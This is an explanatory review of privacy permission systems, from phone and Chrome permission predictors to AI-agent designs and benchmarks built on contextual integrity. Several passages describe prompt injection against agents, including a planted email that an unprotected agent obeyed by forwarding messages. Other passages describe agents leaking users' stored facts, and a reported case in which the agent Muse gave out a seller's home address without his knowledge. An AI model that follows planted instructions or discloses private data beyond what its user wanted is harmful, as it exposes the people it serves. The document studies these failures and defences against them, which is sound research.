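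Nissenbaum criticised this kind of reasoning in 2015, when she examined companies' comments on the Obama White House's proposed privacy bill of rights. Google had written that new internet services rapidly shift consumers' expectations. She argued that expectations set by business practice cannot be used to judge that practice. She made a similar point about Mark Zuckerberg's statement that Facebook had changed privacy norms. That statement would be true by definition if any flow that a platform made possible counted as legitimate. In a 2025 lecture, also called *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, she said that meeting expectations is only a "first approximation" of her theory. The full definition requires flows to follow legitimate norms.

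Wijesekera and colleagues partly avoided the problem by also asking participants whether they would have blocked each request. This measured preferences, which are closer to what a permission system needs but differ from person to person. In the screen-on data, a model based only on the participant's identity fitted the answers much better than one based only on the requesting app. If participants had been applying a shared norm about what each app may do, the app would probably have mattered more. This evidence is weak because the 423 answers were spread over many apps, with little data on each. Participants may also have differed more in their guesses about what an app needed than in their values. The researchers accepted that people might have allowed more requests if they had understood the reasons for them.

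Nissenbaum and Martin's surveys come closer to measuring shared norms, because they ask whether a flow is acceptable rather than whether the respondent would permit it for herself. An example in Nissenbaum's lecture is whether a professor may tell the head of department about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. But surveys still collect opinions, and bad practice can shape opinions as much as it shapes expectations. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that studies of how people use technology mostly identify the flows people find appropriate and rarely evaluate them with the full framework.

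The result of a full evaluation may depend on who does it. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), imagines judges sincerely applying the theory in disputes between individuals and companies that want their data. He predicts that the companies would usually win, because the theory leaves so much open to argument and they can afford better lawyers. He also cites the sociologist James Rule, who doubted that conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. On a phone, the evaluator would probably be the maker of the operating system or the app, and either may profit from the data. A user who decides for herself may be badly informed, but she has no stake in giving her data away.

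If an access would surprise the user, that is therefore a good reason to ask her, but a lack of surprise is a weaker reason not to. Wijesekera and colleagues suggested prompting when an app requests data while out of sight, since a user who agrees to that will probably also agree when she is using the app. Because people differed so much, they also wanted the phone to learn from its owner's answers, asking often at first and less as she answered more. But a user might press "Allow" because she approves of the data flow or because she has given up objecting to it, and the phone would treat both answers the same way.

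## Phones and browsers that predict the user's answer

Several of the researchers behind the study of 36 phones later built the learning system they had called for. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues trained software to predict whether a phone's owner would allow a given request, so that the phone could decide most requests without asking.

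### One question a day

The researchers recruited through PhoneLab, a panel in Buffalo, New York, whose members carry phones that they can modify by remote update. In February and March 2016, 203 members installed a version of Android that logged requests under ten sensitive permissions. The analysis covers the 131 who used it for at least 20 days, and they used it for 32 days on average. Few seem to have been technical, since only 21% of those who answered a survey at the end had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

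About once a day, the phone picked a request that an app had just made and asked the owner whether she would have allowed it. It favoured the most common combinations of app, permission and visibility (whether she could tell the app was running), but asked about each at most three times. The prompt made clear that her answer would not block anything.

Participants wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 requests they judged. Over half of these requests were for the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal where a phone is.

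Participants also differed in how much their answers varied. About 53% either allowed or denied more than 90% of requests, and many of them refused nearly everything. An app's visibility made no measurable difference to this group's answers. The other 47% gave more mixed answers and were more willing to allow requests from apps they could see.

### How the classifier decides

Wijesekera and colleagues began with about 16,000 features, meaning facts about a request or its owner that might help predict the answer. Their most accurate model used just five:

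- whether the requesting app was visible
- the type of permission
- the time of day
- how often the owner had denied this permission to this app at the same level of visibility
- how often she had denied this permission, at the same level of visibility, while the app now on her screen was in the foreground

Suppose a weather app requests a user's location in the background while she is using her banking app. The fourth feature reflects her past answers about the weather app's background requests for location. The fifth reflects her past answers about such requests from other apps while she was banking. The researchers hypothesize that people may be warier when something sensitive is on the screen.

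The name of the requesting app did not help predict the user's answer. Wijesekera and colleagues explain this with contextual integrity. People judge the role an app is playing, and a map app plays a different role when it is giving directions than when it is running unseen. Visibility is a rough clue to that role, but the phone cannot determine what the app will do with the data.

The classifier is a support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary between two kinds of example, here allowed and denied requests. For each new request, it estimates *p*, the probability that the owner would deny it. With the threshold the researchers chose, the phone would deny the request if *p* was above 0.6, allow it if *p* was below 0.4, and otherwise ask her. In one test, the classifier made confident predictions for roughly 90% of requests, a share called its coverage. It was correct on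 96% of those requests and 72% of the rest.

The researchers also tried to predict answers from habits, without asking the owner anything. They guessed that someone who locks her phone by hand cares more about privacy than someone who lets the screen time out. The phones in the study recorded how they were locked, along with web browsing, phone calls and the use of silent mode. A model that combined these habits with the circumstances of each request matched a typical person's answers 75% of the time. Habits are an odd basis for permission, however, because people lock their phones mainly against thieves and nosy relatives, and may not know that doing so affects what their apps can read.

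### What the accuracy figures mean

Accuracy here is the share of a person's answers that a policy would have matched. The figures below are medians across participants.

| Policy | People with mixed answers | People with near-constant answers | Everyone | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install-time permission | 44% | 6% | 25% | 0 |
| Ask-on-first-use | 64% | 93% | 84% | 12 |
| Classifier using other people's answers | 56% | 86% | 67% | 0 |
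| Classifier using habits and circumstances | 56% | 93% | 75% | 0 |
| Classifier after the owner's first answers | about 80% | nearly 100% | 96.8% | 12 |

Install-time permission scores badly because it allows everything, so it is right only when the person would have said yes. Wijesekera and colleagues estimated the accuracy of ask-on-first-use by comparing each person's first answer for an app and permission with their later answers for the same pair. The classifier in the last row learned first from the other 130 participants' answers and then from the owner's first 12.

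The 96.8% accuracy is due in large part to people who nearly always gave the same answer, whom almost any method can predict. For people with mixed answers, the classifier made 43% fewer errors than ask-on-first-use but was still wrong about one time in five. Ten participants, all from this group, had some requests on which the classifier was unsure, and its median accuracy for them was 60%. The researchers suggest limiting prompts for such people or returning to ask-on-first-use.

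The test was also small. Participants gave about 32 answers each, so training the classifier on 12 left at most about 20 per person to test it on. Many of those would have been about combinations of app, permission and visibility that the person had already judged.

### Why first answers looked better than before

The 84% score for ask-on-first-use is surprising, because the same team had concluded from the 36 phones that it fails to meet people's expectations more than half the time. One reason for the gap is that the 84% is a median, and most participants gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who refuses everything, for example, never contradicts her first answer. The median can therefore be high even though 79% of the 131 participants departed from a first answer at least once.

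The choice of questions probably mattered too. The earlier study picked requests for variety, while this one returned to the most common requests, often in the same circumstances, where people are more likely to give the same answer.

The researchers regard 84% as an upper limit because their simulation counted only requests that exposed data, whereas Android may show its prompt when an app merely checks whether the phone has a GPS sensor. In their earlier data, 79% of first requests revealed nothing sensitive. So on a real phone, the answer that governs all later accesses often comes before the app has taken any data.

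The phones logged a sensitive request about every six seconds, and ask-on-first-use would have wrongly granted access in 10% of decisions, or roughly once a minute.

### Fixed profiles and conflicting answers

Sorting users into types can also reduce the number of questions they are asked. In *Follow My Recommendations* (2016), Liu and colleagues tested a privacy assistant that gave each user a profile, analysed the code of their apps and recommended settings they could adopt. According to Wijesekera and colleagues, the assistant made users more aware of what their apps were accessing. Unlike a classifier working in the background, it also left the choice of settings to users.

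They object that such recommendations are static, because each one allows or denies a permission for the whole app, whatever the circumstances of the request.

Wijesekera and colleagues make a sharper criticism of a different study by Liu and colleagues, which grouped users by their privacy preferences and predicted their decisions. That study treated cases where someone had denied an app a permission and later allowed it as noise, and removed them. But such conflicts occurred nearly half the time in the data from the 36 phones. If a user refuses a map app her location in the evening and allows it the next morning on the way to a meeting, her answers conflict only because the record leaves out what she was doing. Deleting those answers removes the best evidence that context matters to her. Some conflicts must still be slips or changes of mind, and Wijesekera and colleagues accept that some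 of their own participants may have answered at random.

In that study, users were also expected to make 10% of decisions themselves, which would mean a prompt every three minutes at the rate of requests on the 36 phones.

### A classifier on working phones

Refusing a request in the 2017 study had no consequences. In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018) ran a classifier on phones where a refusal blocked the data. As in the study of 36 phones, participants used a borrowed phone as their own for a week. After technical faults and other problems, 37 participants had usable data, and the accuracy test included 31.

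The classifier started with the answers of the 131 earlier participants and asked its new user 12 questions. It then made the decisions itself and asked the user only when it was unsure. To keep apps from crashing, the phone gave them harmless data in place of the data it refused to share. For example, an app denied the microphone received a recording of whale song, and an app denied the contact list could see only the entries it had added itself.

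Participants denied 24% of the requests they were asked about, compared with 60% in the earlier study. The classifier matched a typical participant's answers 90% of the time, compared with 80% for ask-on-first-use. The researchers later trained a version on their own computers that reached 95%. They emphasise this figure, but that version never ran on participants' phones.

The classifier was weaker at identifying requests that people would deny, which matters most for privacy. Participants allowed 74% of requests during the test phase, so a phone that allowed everything would have been right about three quarters of the time. Wijesekera and colleagues also calculated an F-score for denials, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a policy catches most of the requests a person would deny and rarely blocks others. Ask-on-first-use scored 0.45 and the classifier 0.50. Most of the classifier's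 errors were allowing requests that participants would have denied.

The rule of asking when unsure rarely applied. After the first 12 prompts, only four people got another, and they got one each. The classifier was wrong about 10% of the time for a typical participant, so it must have been confident in nearly all its mistakes, and prompts triggered by low confidence cannot catch those.

Participants could correct the phone's decisions in a permission manager, which listed recent decisions and let them choose whether an app could access a type of data "always", "when in use" or "never". Fifteen of the 37 opened it, and they made 169 changes. Only six people made any setting stricter. Most said they had loosened settings to get a feature working and tightened them because the data was sensitive.

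These settings overrode the classifier but did not retrain it, because the phone could not determine what circumstances had prompted the change. If a user stopped one app from reading her account names, that did not affect how the classifier treated the next app that tried. Users also had to notice a mistake before they could correct it. When an app crashed, most participants restarted it, and few thought of looking in the permission manager. A false grant causes no crash or other sign. The classifier refused more than 2,000 requests per person per day and allowed about nine times as many, far more than anyone could review.

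### Chrome's quieter prompts

Google has put a more limited predictor into its Chrome browser. Websites often ask for permission to send notifications, and most people don't want them. In *Building a more helpful browser with machine learning*, Bansal (2022) announced a model that would run on the user's device and silence prompts she was unlikely to accept. Instead of the usual pop-up, a small label such as "Notifications blocked" appears by the address bar and soon shrinks to an icon. She can still click it to allow the request.

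*Don't Interrupt Me*, by Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues at Google (2024), gives the fullest account of Chrome's process. Chrome first checks whether the site is among those whose requests people most rarely grant, and if so shows only the icon. Next it checks whether the user has chosen quieter prompts for all sites. If neither applies, it uses the model, provided the user has seen at least four normal prompts in the past 28 days.

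The model uses the shares of recent prompts that the user granted, denied, dismissed and ignored. It also uses the type of permission, whether she is on a phone or a computer, and whether she clicked or typed in the five seconds before the request. It did not use the identity of the requesting site, which caused false denials on some popular sites, such as messaging services, where even users who usually deny requests tend to grant them.

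Google tuned the model so that users would have granted at most 5% of the requests it silenced if they had seen the normal prompt. It set this limit partly to keep any site from losing more than a small share of its permissions.

In June 2023, across more than 20 million prompts on desktop computers, the model handled 43% of notification requests and 24% of location requests. It silenced 96% of the notification requests it handled and 81% of the location requests. Users granted only 1% of the silenced requests, which Harbach and colleagues report as 99% precision. But they count users who never noticed a silenced request as having refused it.

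Their survey of 13,109 Chrome users suggests this happens often. The survey appeared a few seconds after Chrome had silenced a request, and 51% of respondents had not noticed it. A quarter of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to want to allow the request. Only 40% picked a useful first step for doing so from a list of options. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's intentions differ from their behaviour, which is plausible, especially as the survey drew attention to the request. Only about 1.3% of the people invited took part. Still, the 99% figure does not measure how many silenced requests people would have wanted.

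Most respondents (84%) found the feature at least moderately helpful, while 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. For notifications, respondents were less uneasy when told that most users block the site or that its notifications may be disruptive than when told that Chrome had acted on their own past choices. Those who explained their unease most often complained about a lack of control.

Chrome has two safeguards against permanently silencing a user's prompts. It ignores the model's prediction for a fraction of requests and shows the normal prompt, which also provides fresh training data. It also uses the model only if the user has seen at least four normal prompts in the past 28 days. Her old refusals therefore stop affecting which prompts she sees unless she keeps refusing.

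The system now uses more context. Torres (2025), in *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features*, writes that Chrome also considers the quality of the site. According to Chromium's developer documentation, *Permissions Prediction Service (//chrome/browser)*, a model on Google's servers makes the prediction for users who have turned on the setting "Make searches and browsing better". It uses the site's address and a summary of the user's past answers. Another model on the device may first examine an image of the page, and sometimes its text, and send the server a score for how relevant the request seems. Only users who leave the setting off still get the purely on-device prediction that Bansal described. Chrome can therefore judge the context better when the user shares more of it with Google.

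Google is also making the normal prompt less intrusive, which reduces the need to predict the user's answer. Starting with Chrome 155, the notification prompt on Android phones no longer blocks the page, and it expires if the user ignores it (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026, *Lighter notification prompts on Android*). The user can still turn notifications on later from the site's controls.

### Silencing without granting

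Chrome's model can make a permission request quieter but cannot grant it. According to Chromium's documentation, Chrome shows a quiet prompt if the model rates a grant "very unlikely" and the normal prompt in every other case, including when the model fails to run, so a user who has allowed every location request for a year still decides on the next one.

The phone classifier could make both false grants and false denials, while a predictor that can only silence requests cannot cause a false grant. Wijesekera and colleagues point out that a user can supply denied data later but cannot take back data an app already has. Suppose a false grant is *k* times as bad as a false denial. If *q* is the probability that the user would say yes, then granting has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *q*) and denying has an expected cost of *q*. A predictor that has to choose between them should grant only when

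*q* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, *q* must exceed 50%, and if a false grant is nine times as bad, *q* must exceed 90%. The phone classifier required the same confidence for both answers, which makes sense if the errors are equally bad. Chrome's rule amounts to setting *k* to infinity, so no probability of a yes is high enough to skip the question.

Careless answers also do less harm under Chrome's rule than they would with a predictor that could grant access. A user who taps "Allow" out of habit would train that predictor to hand over data she has never thought about. If she dismisses prompts out of habit, Chrome hides more of them, and she may miss a delivery update or a feature she would have liked, but no site gains extra access. She does lose some control, though, if she doesn't notice the quiet prompt or can't work out how to reverse it.

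Chrome takes the same one-sided approach to permissions that users have already granted. Agarwal explains in *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* that it removes notification permission from sites that a user rarely visits and that send her many notifications. Chrome tells her when it does this, and she can restore the permission or turn the feature off. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026) write in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* that Chrome also removes the permission from sites that have repeatedly triggered warnings about suspicious notifications.

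This kind of predictor, however, saves effort only where people mostly refuse. People refuse most notification requests on the web, but phone users in Cao and colleagues' study granted five out of every six requests, so silencing the likely refusals there would leave most of the prompts in place. To remove the rest, the phone would have to grant requests it predicts its owner would approve, which risks granting access the owner would have refused.

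## Assistants that withhold data that does not fit the context

The phone classifiers and Chrome's model predict how a user would answer a question. Other systems check whether a piece of data suits the task, so they don't need a record of the user's past answers. Many of these systems draw on contextual integrity.

Suppose an AI agent keeps a profile of its user with her name, phone number, allergies, medications, relationship status and social security number. On Monday she asks it to fill in a clinic's form before an appointment, and on Tuesday to book a table for dinner. Both the clinic and the restaurant may need to know her allergies, but only the clinic needs to know her medications. Permission to share "health data", granted on Monday, would be too broad on Tuesday. But if the agent asked her about every field, it would save her little work.

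### Selecting the data beforehand

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, divided the work between two language models. A "minimiser" selects data from the profile, and a conversational model talks to the clinic or restaurant using only that selection. For the dinner booking, the process would run as follows:

1. The user states the task.
2. The minimiser receives the task, the names of the fields in her profile and a one-sentence privacy directive, such as "share information that can help with the task". It decides field by field whether she should reveal the data, and gives reasons.
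3. It copies the permitted entries from her profile, perhaps her name, phone number and allergies.
4. The conversational model answers the restaurant's questions from those entries.
5. If the restaurant wants something else, the request goes to the user. Her approval releases only the field in question.

The order matters because a dishonest third party may invent circumstances that seem to justify a request. An ordinary assistant bases its reply on the third party's question, the task and the user's whole profile. AirGapAgent replaces the whole profile with the data its minimiser selects. The minimiser's inputs are the task and the profile, but not the question, so nothing the third party writes can enlarge the selection.

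Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on 20 invented people with 26 profile fields each. According to their labels, a doctor's appointment and a restaurant booking called for the same decision on only 13 of the 26 fields. An assistant built on Google's Gemini Ultra, with access to the whole profile, protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% when the third party tried to mislead it. With the minimiser, it protected 97% under the same manipulation.

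The user has to deal only with exceptions, but she doesn't hear about it when the minimiser shares too much. If it wrongly withholds her allergies, the restaurant can ask for them and she can approve, but no one asks her when it wrongly includes her relationship status. The test was also easier than real use, because every fact was in its own labelled field and the third party asked only one question.

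### A policy for each task

An agent can also do harm through its actions. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that covers actions as well. At the start of each task, a language model writes a short policy, which ordinary code then enforces.

In their example, a user called Alice asks an agent to fetch her unread work emails and respond to any urgent ones. The policy-writing model receives her request, the documentation for the agent's tools and some "trusted context", meaning information that the developer believes outsiders cannot manipulate. Here this includes the names and email addresses of the people on her system. The model does not read the emails themselves, because their senders could have planted instructions in them. It returns rules like these:

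| Tool | Allowed? | Conditions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send email | Yes | From Alice, to a work address, with "urgent" in the subject line | Urgent work emails need a response |
| Delete email | No | None | The task involves no deletion |

The code checks each command the agent proposes against the rules. If a command breaks a rule, the code tells the agent why and the agent can try something else, but it gives up after repeated failures. Persuasive text in an email cannot affect this check, because the code only matches patterns.

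Pattern matching has its own weaknesses. The rule above would block Alice's reply to an email headed "Server down", however urgent the email was. The rule also doesn't restrict the body of a message, so a similar policy for the dinner booking could allow the agent to write only to the restaurant's address and still let it mention the user's medications.

Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent on 20 email and filing tasks, five times each. On average, it completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They then planted an email asking the reader to forward messages about security problems. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its user had only asked it to sort her mail. With Conseca, it forwarded them only when she had asked it to perform the tasks in her urgent emails.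 One planted message in an invented mailbox is weak evidence, but it shows a policy changing with the purpose of the task.

This approach fails for some tasks. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email says, a policy writer that cannot read the email cannot determine what to allow. Developers can ask users to approve the policy before the task begins, which would replace many prompts with one. But users would have to rely on the plain-language reasons, and Conseca relies on experts to check that these match the actual conditions. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect people to tire less of such confirmations, but did not test this with users.

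### Training a model to withhold

Both designs put a barrier around an existing model. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) instead tried to improve the model's own judgement. They argue that real data is too entangled for strict separation. For example, an agent searching a user's files for her doctor's referral may retrieve a letter that also describes her insurance cover. Lan repeats the argument in the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

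OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the training data in three stages. It started from a random combination of a setting (such as email or chat), a field (such as health care or hospitality) and one of three principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. It expanded each combination into a short scenario, listing the types of information that the task required and those that the principle restricted. Finally, it made up names, a conversation and other details, mixing the two kinds of information without labels. This produced 729 examples, of which 590 were used for training.

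In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same request, a formula scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Here the model first had to write out whether each item was appropriate to share, and then complete the task. The score was

*R* = (required keywords present ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords present ÷ all restricted keywords)

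or −1 if the answer did not follow the required format. On the clinic's form, an answer with every required detail and half of the restricted ones would score 0.5. Sharing everything scores 0, and so does sharing nothing, so the model can gain only by telling the two kinds of information apart. But the formula detects only exact keywords. If "diabetes" is restricted and the answer mentions insulin injections, the model loses no points.

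After training, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B left out all the restricted information in 75% of its answers on 73 test examples, up from 47%. The share of answers that also contained everything required rose from 30% to 48%, so more than half still leaked restricted information or omitted required information. Mistral-7B improved most on this combined measure, from 24% to 73%.

PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations, offers a check on whether the training carries over to more realistic tasks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* gives these results:

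| Model | Answers that leaked, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 18.5% |

Llama's low starting leak rate is misleading because many of its answers were unhelpful. Among its helpful answers, the leak rate fell from 38.9% to 29.4%.

These gains may not last through later training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model worse at identifying which stored facts a task needs. A trained model also has no list of rules for the user to read or correct, whereas she could read a Conseca policy before the task starts.

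### What agents still disclose

An assistant can more easily tell the clinic and the restaurant apart once than every day for a year. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten invented people, each with about 147 stored facts and 45 tasks, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to a doctor. The model received all the facts as its memory and wrote a message for each task five times.

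They counted a fact as leaked if any of these messages revealed it where it did not belong. They also measured how many of the necessary facts the messages included.

| Model | Facts leaked at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The leak measure is strict, since a fact counts as leaked if even one message out of more than 200 wrongly reveals it. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts when it did one task once, 9.6% over 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it repeated those 40 tasks five times. A strict measure suits an assistant in daily use because small risks add up over many messages. If a fact has probability *p* of leaking in each message, the chance that it leaks at least once in *n* messages is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 messages.

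*It Takes Two* (2026) applied Lan and colleagues' training method to this test, using a small Qwen model. After 48 tasks, the trained model had leaked about 21% of facts, compared with 26% for the untrained one. A newer training method kept the figure below 5%.

More recent models still leak sensitive information. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated workspace with email, a calendar and notes, on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. New messages arrived between tasks. A hidden list recorded who was entitled to know each sensitive fact, and agents could complete every task without telling anyone else.

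Staab and colleagues compared ordinary agents with agents that used PrivacyFlow, a planning procedure. Before acting, an agent using PrivacyFlow notes where each piece of data came from and why it was collected. It then considers what the recipient already knows and what they could infer from the new information. If the plan is too risky, the agent tries to leave data out, make it less precise or mask it, and asks the user only as a last resort.

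| Model | Sequences without a leak: ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow | Task score (0 to 1): ordinary agent | With PrivacyFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 |

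Telling an agent to protect privacy did little. On the three models where Staab and colleagues tried it, the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash. PrivacyFlow worked much better, but it roughly quadrupled Gemini's running time and often left tasks less complete. Half of the remaining leaks that the researchers classified came from sharing more detail than necessary, such as a full street address when a postcode was enough.

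Between 86% and 92% of the ordinary agents' leaks occurred on tasks they otherwise completed successfully. In those cases, the user gets what she asked for and sees no sign of the leak. In the dinner example, she would have her table and might never learn what the agent had told the restaurant about her health.

PrivacyFlow can also ask the user when it is unsure, but how often it did depended heavily on the model. It consulted the user on 3% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89% with GPT-5.4. If approved requests count as safe, the share of sequences that GPT-5.4 completed acceptably rises from 70% to 98%. That figure is weak evidence about real users, because another language model played the user and accepted most of what the agent proposed. A person asked about nine tasks in ten would probably stop reading the questions.

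An agent might do better to put some of these questions in terms of the situation. For instance, it could ask the user whether a form comes from her own clinic, which she can answer more easily than whether to release eleven fields. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi and colleagues (2025) used models' explanations of their decisions to identify missing context, and supplying that context improved precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%.

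### Who decides what fits

Each of these results depends on an answer key that lists which disclosures are appropriate. In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue that such keys do not represent the norms that Nissenbaum's theory requires. They examined nine projects, including AirGapAgent. Most used the theory's five parameters to describe information flows, but none compared the flows with established social norms or assessed whether those norms were legitimate.

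They classify AirGapAgent as data minimisation, which is a different idea of privacy from contextual integrity. Suppose an employer's form asks staff to list their medications. A rule to share whatever the task requires, taken literally, would release the list, because the form cannot be completed without it. An assistant applying contextual integrity would first consider whether employers should receive such information at all. In contrast, a diner who tells the restaurant that it is her wedding anniversary shares more than the booking requires, but breaks no norm.

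Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also reject law and surveys, the usual substitutes for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. They regard the preferences that surveys collect as only a starting point for finding norms. They add that a model's judgment of a disclosure can change when someone rewords the question or reorders the possible answers, so a single test may be unreliable.

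In a brief reply included in the dissertation, Lan and colleagues accept that norms vary, change over time and may be difficult to encode completely, but argue that even partial adherence can make agents more trustworthy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also see some value in the existing work, but want researchers who minimise data to say so and to describe the theory as an inspiration. This is a reasonable request, since a product said to uphold "contextual integrity" sounds as though someone has established which disclosures are right, a problem Bagdasarian and colleagues had openly left to future work. The two sides have since worked together on a Google report about open problems in agent privacy, which Staab and colleagues cite. Its authors include Bagdasarian, Tsai, Shvartzshnaider and Nissenbaum.

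Settled norms for AI agents may not exist yet. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity as a result.

Language models produced most of the answer keys. GPT-4 labelled information as required or restricted in Lan and colleagues' training data. Gemini models wrote the scenarios and hidden lists for Staab and colleagues' test, and one of them judged the results. For CIMemories, GPT-5 labelled each fact while playing three kinds of people, from very private to unconcerned, and Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They also tested GPT-5, so its score may be inflated.

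Keeping only the agreed labels avoids penalising a model for a debatable choice, but it also removes the cases where a user would most want a say. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the CIMemories dataset for leaving a large part of its data unlabelled, and at least some of the unlabelled cases are ones where the three imagined people disagreed or GPT-5 was unsure. An agent that did well on the labelled cases could still handle the disputed ones badly.

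Law is a more public standard, and *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to comply with it. Laws can determine what an assistant should share on parts of the clinic's form, but few address what a diner should tell a restaurant. Human annotators can judge such everyday cases, but projects usually have only a few annotators. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu mention a form-filling project that relied on eight people to estimate what the wider population would expect.

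These systems take only limited account of the user's own wishes, through AirGapAgent's one-sentence directive or an occasional request for approval. But *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that context alone cannot determine what to share, because people in the same situation accept different levels of disclosure.

*This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which a man used Meta's new agent, Muse, to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the man's home address and arranged a pickup, but he did not realise that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authority he had already given.

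A buyer who is collecting an item needs the seller's address, so a check on whether the data suited the task might well have allowed the message. But the seller complained that he had not known about the message. Another seller might have preferred not to be asked, and an agent cannot tell which kind of seller it works for without knowing something about that person.

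## A permission assistant that learns from past answers

Wu and colleagues built a prototype "permission assistant" that predicts whether a user would let an agent pass a given piece of data to a given tool. It bases each prediction on the user's earlier answers and those of similar people.

The paper argues that people use agents to save themselves work, so an agent that stops to ask about every item defeats much of its purpose. It cites research in which voice assistant users wanted control but preferred automated decisions with few interruptions. Predictors like those built for phones would not be enough, because they need retraining whenever a new type of data appears, which happens all the time with agents.

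### Training an imaginary assistant

To collect training answers, Wu and colleagues recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online research, and excluded two whose responses were invalid. Participants spent about 18 minutes on a website where they trained a futuristic personal assistant. The scenarios covered eight domains, including travel, finance and entertainment. In one, the user asks for a home workout plan, and the assistant would get her gender from a fitness app.

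Each participant answered five questions about which tools and data a task required, and 20 about permissions. For each piece of data in a permission question, participants chose one of four answers. "Always share" and "never share" were permanent. The other two were a yes or a no for that occasion only, and the assistant would ask again next time.

In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need. To encourage participants to be careful, Wu and colleagues asked about their privacy concerns at the start and warned them in every permission question that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data.

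### What participants allowed

Willingness to share automatically varied a great deal between domains:

| Domain | Always share | Never share |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |
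| All domains | 33.8% | 10.7% |

In the remaining answers, more than half of the total, participants decided for the present and wanted the assistant to ask again next time.

Answers also varied within domains. For travel tasks, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving their calendar but only 17.8% of those involving their cloud drive, where the assistant would fetch documents such as passport scans. For another 56.3% of the cloud drive requests, they agreed to share but wanted to be asked next time.

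Almost all participants (97%) over-permissioned at least once, meaning they shared data that a task did not need, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. Withholding necessary data was also common, but less so. Nobody made the appropriate choice for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items.

Participants were more careful with sensitive data. They withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases where the task required it, and a child's name in 65%. Wu and colleagues count these refusals as under-permissioning, but many seem deliberate, and a made-up name would sometimes have worked as well. Participants overshared the name of their online workspace 88.9% of the time, probably because it seemed harmless and they were unsure whether the tool needed it.

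Wu and colleagues also compared participants' decisions with what they believed the task required:

| Task needed the data | Participant thought it did | Always share | Yes, ask next time | No, ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 41.8% | 47.1% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Yes | No | 31.1% | 36.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| No | Yes | 30.2% | 48.2% | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| No | No | 16.6% | 21.0% | 21.1% | 41.4% |

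When participants wrongly thought data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time (the rounded figures in the table add up to slightly more). Wu and colleagues conclude that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. Participants also shared 37.6% of the data that they correctly thought unnecessary, so not knowing what the tool required may explain some of the oversharing, but not all of it.

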